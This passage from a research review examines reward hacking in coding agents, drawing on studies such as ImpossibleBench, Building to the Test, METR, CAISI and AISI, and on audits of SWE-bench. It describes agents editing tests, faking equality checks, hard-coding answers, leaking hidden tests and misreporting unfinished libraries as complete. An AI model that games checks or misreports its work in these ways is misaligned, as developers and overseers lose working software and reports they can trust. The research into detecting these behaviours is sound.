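At some point, another attempt does more harm than good. If accepting a defective program does as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, the agent in this mixed example should stop after two attempts, even if attempts use no resources. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits in their data. When a defective program did four times as much harm as a sound one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. The limit varied a lot between models, and for some it was much higher when defects did little harm.

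These experiments used short functions and older models that developers have since replaced, and the agents could not learn from failed attempts. An agent that reads the error messages might write correct programs more often on later attempts. It might also learn what the tests don't check, which an agent cannot do when its attempts are independent.

### A proof about imperfect proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be safe no matter how someone optimizes it. They compared *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected score than another on the proxy but a lower expected value on the true objective. Otherwise it is *unhackable*.

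In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because a plan that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

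The main theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the system can choose from all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a region where every probability can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Restricting the system to policies that are close to the best, or to those that are almost deterministic, therefore does not avoid this result.

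The theorem is powerful because it covers agents that choose at random. Suppose two programs both pass 90% of the tests, but the first is better. An agent that always delivers the first has an expected score of 90%. Another agent usually delivers the second, but one time in a hundred it delivers a third program that passes every test. Its expected score is 90.1%, although its software is usually worse. If the third program is good enough to make up for this on average, a small enough chance of delivering it would still give the second agent the higher score while leaving its software worse on average. So when agents can choose at random, any difference in quality that the tests miss can lead to the worse agent scoring higher.

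Without mixing, Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. Choosing one program from a list of finished drafts is a finite case. Training a model is closer to the case with mixing, because it adjusts probabilities continuously. The proof shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, so a developer can't use it to check whether a particular test suite is one.

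Zhao and colleagues summarise the theorem as proof that almost no proxy is unhackable, which leaves out these conditions. Skalse and colleagues are more cautious. They call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no search would find any of the policies it misranks. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice.

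*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to worse performance on the true objective than the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the earlier one.

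The difference matters for the retry example. Compared with a single attempt, ten attempts would not count as hacking, because more tasks end with sound software, although the score becomes less trustworthy. The fake compiler would count as hacking if it is compared with the genuine draft it replaced. The strongest claim of the pessimistic view, that optimization eventually makes the software worse, needs evidence like the fake compiler, where the result is worse than the starting point.

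### Over-optimised reward models

Some of the clearest evidence comes from text rather than code. In RLHF, a *reward model* produces automated ratings that imitate human ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimized too hard for such ratings. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' ratings and scored those answers with the large model.

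The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in the true score followed

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write, and it grows slowly with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it also predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a somewhat different curve that also rose and then fell.

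A larger reward model had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. Training the reward model on more data also helped. When a larger model wrote the answers, it gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but it did not over-optimise more. This counts against a simple version of the pessimistic view, in which a more capable system always exploits a given measure faster, although the researchers tried only two sizes of the model that wrote the answers.

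Of the four mechanisms, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers that are far too long. Regressional failure alone could not explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula true quality always rises with the score. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure, and warned that the curves might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, so they are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks for a coding agent today.

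### Speed gains that disappear in use

In an earlier study appended to the *SpecBench* paper, Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in code. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve existing programs over 100 steps. At each step, the agent changed the code, saw a public score and continued from promising versions. A private score, hidden from the agent, measured whether the change was useful.

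In the study, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that perform single operations on a graphics processor, on 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench. The public score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score for these tasks used a limited set of test cases, and the private score used the full set.

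In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones, the public score improved but the private one did not. For kernels, the gap between public and private success grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Some edits were shortcuts, such as code that worked only for a narrow range of input shapes or switched off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs in order to learn.

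The high rate for kernels probably overstates how often this happened. Zhao and colleagues count every public gain without a private gain as reward hacking, even if the kernel really is faster. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. Such a gain would still mislead a developer who looked only at the public score, but it is a different problem from code that works only in the test.

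The growth over time also partly reflects how tasks are counted. A task counts only once its public score has improved, and more tasks reach that point as the agent takes more steps. The rise to 57.8% therefore shows that long searches produced many gains that did not carry over to real use, but not that they undid real improvements made earlier. In the later *SpecBench* runs, extra search steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and the worst gaps often widened.

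The researchers also tested whether self-critique helps. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its own changes and scores and assessed whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, later prompts included the warning.

| When the model reviewed its own work | Kernels: public gain only | Algorithms: public gain only |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
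| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every new best score reduced the problem by 19 points for kernels but increased it by 21 points for algorithms. Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences are probably chance. The algorithmic results come from only ten tasks and varied widely between trials. At best, self-critique helps in some settings that a developer could not have predicted.

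### How far one can push a good measure

Defenders of testing can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion that better measures only postpone the problem. The claim that every measure *eventually* fails is hard to test, because when a measure holds up, someone can always say it has not been optimized far enough. A developer needs to know whether the measure fails within the amount of searching an agent will actually do.

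One reply is that developers can keep some tests out of the search. Suppose that quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points across an agent's drafts. On average, the highest-scoring of ten drafts will score about 22 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 11 points above. On a held-out test with independent noise, the same draft will score about 11 points above the mean on average, because that test was not used to choose it. Developers can make this correction without knowing the variances.

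Held-out tests protect against this problem only if their errors are independent of those in the visible tests. If both sets omit invalid C programs, a compiler that accepts such programs will do well on both. Held-out tests also become less protective with repeated use. A team that checks the held-out score after each of ten runs and releases the best version has selected for that score too, even if no agent saw the tests.

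Developers can therefore write new tests from time to time. Gao and colleagues analyse a similar approach for reward models, in which developers periodically train a new model on fresh human ratings. For reinforcement learning, they calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final true score. The gain is largest where over-optimization is worst, but each further round adds less. Renewing the measure does not reduce regressional failure, since each new measure has its own noise. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and they did not test it by experiment.

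The other reply is that a measure close enough to the goal can withstand a lot of optimization. Suppose that for every program the agent could write, the score is within *e* points of the program's true quality. The quality of the highest-scoring program must then be within 2*e* points of the best program's, because at worst the score overrates the chosen program by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*. If the maximum error is 2 points, even an unlimited search would choose a program at most 4 points worse than the best.

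The word "any" is too broad, because a measure's error may have a known limit everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an error can instead be small on tested examples and much larger on the solutions that optimization reaches. For example, a developer might compare a test suite with expert judgement on 200 ordinary programs, find a typical error of 2 points, and still be wrong by 97 points about the one program that a search selects. It would be more informative to measure the error on programs that such a search has already selected, and to repeat the measurement whenever the search becomes longer or the agent changes.

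## Are hidden defects gaming or unfinished work?

When a good score hides a defect, what the developer should change depends on the cause. If the agent couldn't build a feature or never got round to it, more tests of that feature or a more capable model should help. If the agent shaped the program to fit the tests, the developer needs checks the agent can't see, or instructions and training that make it less likely to take shortcuts.

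A developer can't tell from a score which of these happened. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured in *SpecBench* doesn't distinguish a rare deliberate exploit, such as the compiler's lookup table, from the more common failure to combine features. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that this gap is only a comparison of test results, whereas hard-coded answers and altered tests can be observed directly.

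For some purposes, the cause of a hidden defect doesn't matter. NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The cause is also irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether a compiler works, but someone who has to prevent the next defect needs to know it.

### One library, with and without the tests

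In *Building to the Test*, Ma and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the tests on the agent. The agent had to port the table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, about 5,800 lines of code, from React to Angular. The written task asked for standalone building blocks and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. The agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which used Claude Opus 4.7 in nine runs and GPT-5.5 in the other nine.

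The researchers varied the agents' access to the 222 browser tests. In six runs, the agents had no access and had to choose their own way of checking the work. In another six, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but were warned to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, the agents had the same access without the warning, and were told to verify the work with the tests. Their instructions also left out some general guidance, so the last two groups differed in more than the warning.

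| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Library functions missing or unused (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
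| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The last column comes from an audit of the delivered code for four features that have to keep track of state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, the researchers looked for library code that implements it, then checked whether the demo application calls that code. They made 48 such checks across the 12 runs with access to the tests. In 12 checks, the library contained the feature, but the demo duplicated the code and never called the library's version. In 8 others, the library lacked the feature.

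To confirm the audit, they disabled library code and reran the tests, as in the resizing example from the opening section. Disabling each of the 12 unused functions in turn never changed a result. But in two runs whose demos used the library for keyboard navigation, disabling that code made 15 of the 34 tests fail in one run and 7 in the other.

When given access to the tests but not the warning, GPT-5.5 left part of its library missing or unused in five of six runs, and Claude did so in two of six. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the difference is only suggestive.

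The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests, but the agent opened the test tool's help text once and never ran the suite. It finished in about nine minutes, and its library contained all four functions. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests triggers the problem, not just having them available. That is plausible, but it rests on one run.

The 12 unused functions also have no proper comparison. Neither the agents without access to the tests nor the agent that ignored them delivered a demo that the tests could run against, so the researchers wrote a host application for each of these libraries and connected the two themselves. The audit therefore could not have found an agent-written demo that bypassed the library in these runs.

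The missing functions are better evidence. All six libraries built without the tests had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing. GPT-5.5 was clearly able to write these functions, because it wrote all three every time it worked without the tests, but it left all three out of the library in two of the runs where it used the tests. The evidence from keyboard navigation is less clear, because one of Claude's libraries built without the tests had no component for arrow-key navigation, but the audit still counted that function as sound.

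It is also unclear how well the unused library code works, because Ma and colleagues scored those runs only through the agents' own demos. They could have connected the libraries to a host application, as they did for the runs without tests, but such scores depend on how carefully someone writes the host. One GPT-5.5 score fell from 170 to 148 when the researchers noticed that their host application supplied navigation that the library lacked.

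The Claude runs with access to the tests also left out smaller parts of the work. Each run without access wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests and the manifest needed to publish an Angular library. None of the six runs with access wrote its own unit tests or the manifest, including the four whose libraries passed the audit. The agents had also chosen different build tools, which may explain some of the missing manifests.

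### Whether an agent can game an honest test

Ma and colleagues say this is not reward hacking because the tests are fair and set no false target. That argument addresses only the false-failure rate *r*, which is zero if every correct port passes. The false-pass rate *f* can still be high. The task required a reusable library, but none of the 222 tests checks whether anyone can reuse it, so a single application file with no library was able to score 221.

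A proxy can leave out a requirement without being hackable, as Skalse and colleagues showed with the cleaning reward that ignored the kitchen. But in the library task, an agent could raise its score by working on the demo while the library got worse or was never built. That fits the definition of specification gaming, and it is reasonable to call it reward hacking too, since the agents were working towards the test results.

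The paper leaves open whether the agents knew what they were doing. It says the behavior could be a failure of integrity or a failure of competence. If it is a failure of integrity, the agent is "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this isn't reward hacking.

The logs partly support that reading. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four functions. But in another run, Claude wrote about checking what the tests expected to "understand the minimum implementation needed", and its library passed the audit on all four. A developer who relied on such phrases would have wrongly flagged Claude's run as gaming.

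The agents' final messages are just as ambiguous. Several agents reported that the library was finished and listed functions it did not have. An agent might write that to mislead, or because it had lost track of where it had put the code. Claude's runs lasted 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and in some runs it called the tests more than a hundred times. An agent that spends hours fixing failures in a demo could come to treat the demo as the product. The library would then be unfinished for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability to write a sorting function.

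The study covers one task, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions, and the researchers designed and carried out the audit themselves. They released the code and the audit script so others can check it. They say they don't know how common the problem is.

### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes a pass much easier to interpret. It alters the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent that follows the specification must fail. One version changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. The other adds an assertion that conflicts with an existing one, so that no ordinary program can satisfy both.

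Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded an altered test if the reference patch or the unchanged code passed it. They told the agents to give the specification priority, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass on the altered tests as cheating.

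GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the rule against editing tests but found another way to pass. One Django test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed a contradictory database test by counting the calls to a function and returning a different answer on the second call. Neither workaround looks like a half-finished version of the requested feature.

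When the researchers hid the tests, the share of impossible tasks that agents passed fell almost to zero. Vague task descriptions therefore don't explain the passes agents achieved when they could see the tests. If the descriptions had been vague enough for an honest patch to satisfy an altered test by luck, a noticeable number of patches should have passed even with the tests hidden. However, hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, sound versions of the tasks.

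The researchers also let agents read the tests but restored the originals before grading. Legitimate performance recovered, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less because it had mostly relied on editing tests. The other tricks, such as the object that equals everything, still worked.

Cheating also depended heavily on the instructions. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. The instructions made no significant difference to how well models did on the original tasks, so the drop in cheating did not reflect a change in GPT-5's programming ability. In a separate trial on SWE-bench, agents could end a task by flagging it for a person. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus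 4.1.

Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were easier to begin with, although one might expect agents to cheat when a task is beyond them. This may be partly because cheating in a large, complicated project also takes some understanding of the code.

Even here, passing the test doesn't show what the model intended. In one Django task, the agent had to replace outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that supported both names and preferred the old one. It justified this as backward compatibility, which is often a good reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

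#### Newer models and faulty tests

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old, and later results vary widely by model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar problems, each with one faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking a stated rule. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In a follow-up experiment, it cheated in 4 of 68 cases with ordinary instructions and in 30 of 68 when it was also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

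That one sentence gives no hint about how to pass the faulty test and cannot have made the model worse at programming. The rise in cheating is therefore good evidence that, at least for GPT-5.6 Luna, what the model understood about acceptance affected its behaviour.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models from 2026 nine competition problems whose tests contained real errors, such as rejecting valid alternative answers. The models hard-coded answers or edited test files in 23.6% of runs, compared with close to zero on nine similar problems with sound tests. The rate on faulty tests is probably lower for current models in general, because Gomez screened 14 models and kept only the eight that had cheated at least 8% of the time.

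The rate fell to 5.3% when agents had a written policy against such shortcuts and a tool for reporting faulty tests. Two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. The share of problems solved hardly changed. If agents had been cheating only because they couldn't solve the problems, one would expect more failures as cheating fell.

Gomez also counted a run as hacking if the agent edited a test file but then submitted a correct program. So an agent can game a check and still deliver correct software, and defective software can pass without any gaming.

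These experiments measure what agents do when the test and the task conflict. Most hidden defects arise without such a conflict, so a cheating rate of 76% on impossible tasks is very weak evidence of what share of ordinary defects gaming causes.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its ordinary evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

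| Benchmark | What models did | Share of logs (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or fitted the code to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

The 0.2% consists of five tasks that OpenAI's o4-mini passed. In one, a check inside the program failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini commented out the check instead. CAISI also ran four other models on the benchmark, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found no such cases.

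The *SWE-ABS* tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the same benchmark. The two figures come from different models, and CAISI's is only a lower bound. But even if CAISI had missed nine in ten cases of grader gaming, gaming would explain only a small part of those rejections. The agents also cannot see the grading tests, so most of the hidden defects in these patches are probably mistakes or incomplete fixes.

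Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. CAISI saw agents on SWE-bench edit the tests, which had no effect because the benchmark restores the originals before grading. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding model, uses a rubric that separately records whether the agent tried to manipulate the result and whether the attempt could have changed the score. A developer who wants to correct a score needs to know which attempts could have changed it, but failed attempts also matter when deciding how far to trust an agent.

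More recent models try to cheat fairly often in security evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating did so. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In these tasks, the model has to break into systems, so looking for a way round an obstacle is part of the task, and the rates may not apply to building a web application.

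### One model with three time horizons

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, faced this decision when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

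GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

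Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes that it could, though it never showed that ability. Dropping the attempt avoids both assumptions but removes the tasks on which the estimate most depends. To find out whether the model can do those tasks honestly, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR also believes that how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often models cheat, so the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect the wording of its instructions.

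### Telling the two apart

The most direct way to separate gaming from unfinished work is to change only the agent's access to the tests. If a function is missing because the agent can't build it, it should be missing about as often with access as without. If the agent is building to the tests, access should improve its results on everything they cover and worsen them on requirements they leave out. Ma and colleagues found roughly this second pattern, with agents passing 33 to 74 more tests while parts of the library disappeared.

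The agents with access to the tests also received a copy of the original component's demo pages, which may itself have encouraged them to build a demo. A repeat of the study could isolate the effect of the tests by giving every agent those pages and requiring every agent to deliver a demo along with its library.

It could also tell some of the agents that someone would connect their library to a new application. If GPT-5.5 then delivered a complete library, lack of ability could not explain the earlier results. But this reminder would help both an agent that had forgotten the requirement and one that had ignored it, so this step alone could not prove gaming.

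Logs can sometimes show clearly that an agent gamed the task, as when it copies an expected answer out of a hidden file. The absence of such evidence is a much weaker sign that it didn't, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Ma and colleagues could read only summaries of the agents' reasoning, because the providers encrypt the rest. Reviewing models also miss a lot of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of it on short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

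CAISI got better results by giving its reviewing models the intended solution and examples of what to look for. It combined the verdicts of several models, and people checked every successful cheat before CAISI reported it. The intended solution helped most on security puzzles, where the models had been flagging legitimate solutions as cheating, but a developer building something new has no intended solution to supply.

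An auditor can check the delivered software without relying on what the agent wrote about its work. The auditor can disable the library and see whether the test results change, as Ma and colleagues did, or use the library in an application the agent has never seen. The second test would also show whether the unused code works, and therefore whether the developer has to connect a finished library or build one.

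## Do evaluations pass bad work or reject good work?

Some researchers think that scores overstate what coding agents can do, because reviewers keep finding faults in work that passed the tests. Others think that scores understate it, because reviewers who examine the failures keep finding broken tests and clumsy evaluators. Both sides have good evidence, but they mostly examined different sets of work.

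Suppose that agents submit 100 patches, half of them sound.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches | 40 | 10 |
| Defective patches | 25 | 25 |

The score is 65%, which is 15 points too high. Someone who reviews only the passes will find that 25 of 65 (38%) are defective and call the tests too lenient, while someone who reviews only the failures will find that 10 of 35 (29%) are sound and call the tests too strict. If the tests had rejected 25 sound patches instead of 10, the score would have been 50%, which is correct, but half the verdicts would have been wrong.

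Real benchmarks both pass bad work and reject good work. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that ran specially written answers through the official graders of several benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. On MCP-Atlas, which uses a model as the grader, the model rejected a correct but reworded answer on 47 of 500 tasks, and on 72 tasks it gave different verdicts for identical input.

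*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a single test suite. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. But these counts don't measure how much damage each defect did. On one fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It used formulas from the task description and reported zero for a key diagnostic that the grader never recomputed.

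### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

The best evidence that scores overstate the quality of agents' work comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge into the main version or send back. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

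The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR told them that some patches came from people, but not which ones. A maintainer might still have recognised an old patch or guessed who wrote it from the style. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

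The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since the projects had merged all of the human patches, METR treated 68% as the best result a patch writer could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The automated score was on average 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' after this adjustment (standard error 2.7), and 34.9 points above without it. These differences imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

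This adjustment inverts the pass-rate formula, with the maintainers as the evaluator, a false-failure rate *r* of 32% and a false-pass rate *f* of zero. Neither rate is certain. The 32% comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

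Maintainers also sometimes merge patches that they should have sent back. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents claimed made a program faster, and only 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain. If METR's maintainers let through some bad patches too, the adjusted score is too high.

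#### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could fault a patch for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on still more issues, but maintainers rejected many of the additional patches for poor code quality, so the share they accepted barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models.

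Some of the 24-point gap therefore concerns code that works but that a maintainer would not want to look after. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, while the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected a fifth of passing patches. Such code probably explains much of the difference, because the tests check only behaviour. Whether poor style counts as a defect depends on the buyer. It hardly matters to someone who wants a one-off script, but a project that will maintain the code for ten years has good reason to include style requirements in the specification.

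#### How far the result reaches

METR also looked at whether the gap is growing, but calls its finding on the trend fragile. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the difference was reversed.

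METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where an acceptable patch had failed. But the patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also rejected a third of the merged human patches, so they may have rejected one or two good patches here.

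Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its patch after a review, as human contributors usually can, so METR does not claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Developers have since replaced all five models, and newer ones may do better.

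Merge rates in everyday use are much higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. But developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for changes before they merge the result, so this figure doesn't contradict METR's.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was a smaller forerunner of the study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole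 task. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and the human versions of these changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with 17 in the later study.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, looked mainly at whether the benchmark rejected good work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even with a correct solution.

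In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read type annotations. The official fix includes a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails before the tests can check what it does.

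In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the fix for one SymPy issue resolved three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault and then fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because o3, a strong model, often failed them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rest probably include fewer problems of this kind, since o3 could pass their tests consistently.

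OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

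Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers most often chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the investigating agents did so for only 4.1%. The highest score at the time was 80.3%, but only 66–73% of the tasks were sound by OpenAI's two counts. The leading model must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 points of its score, depending on the count.

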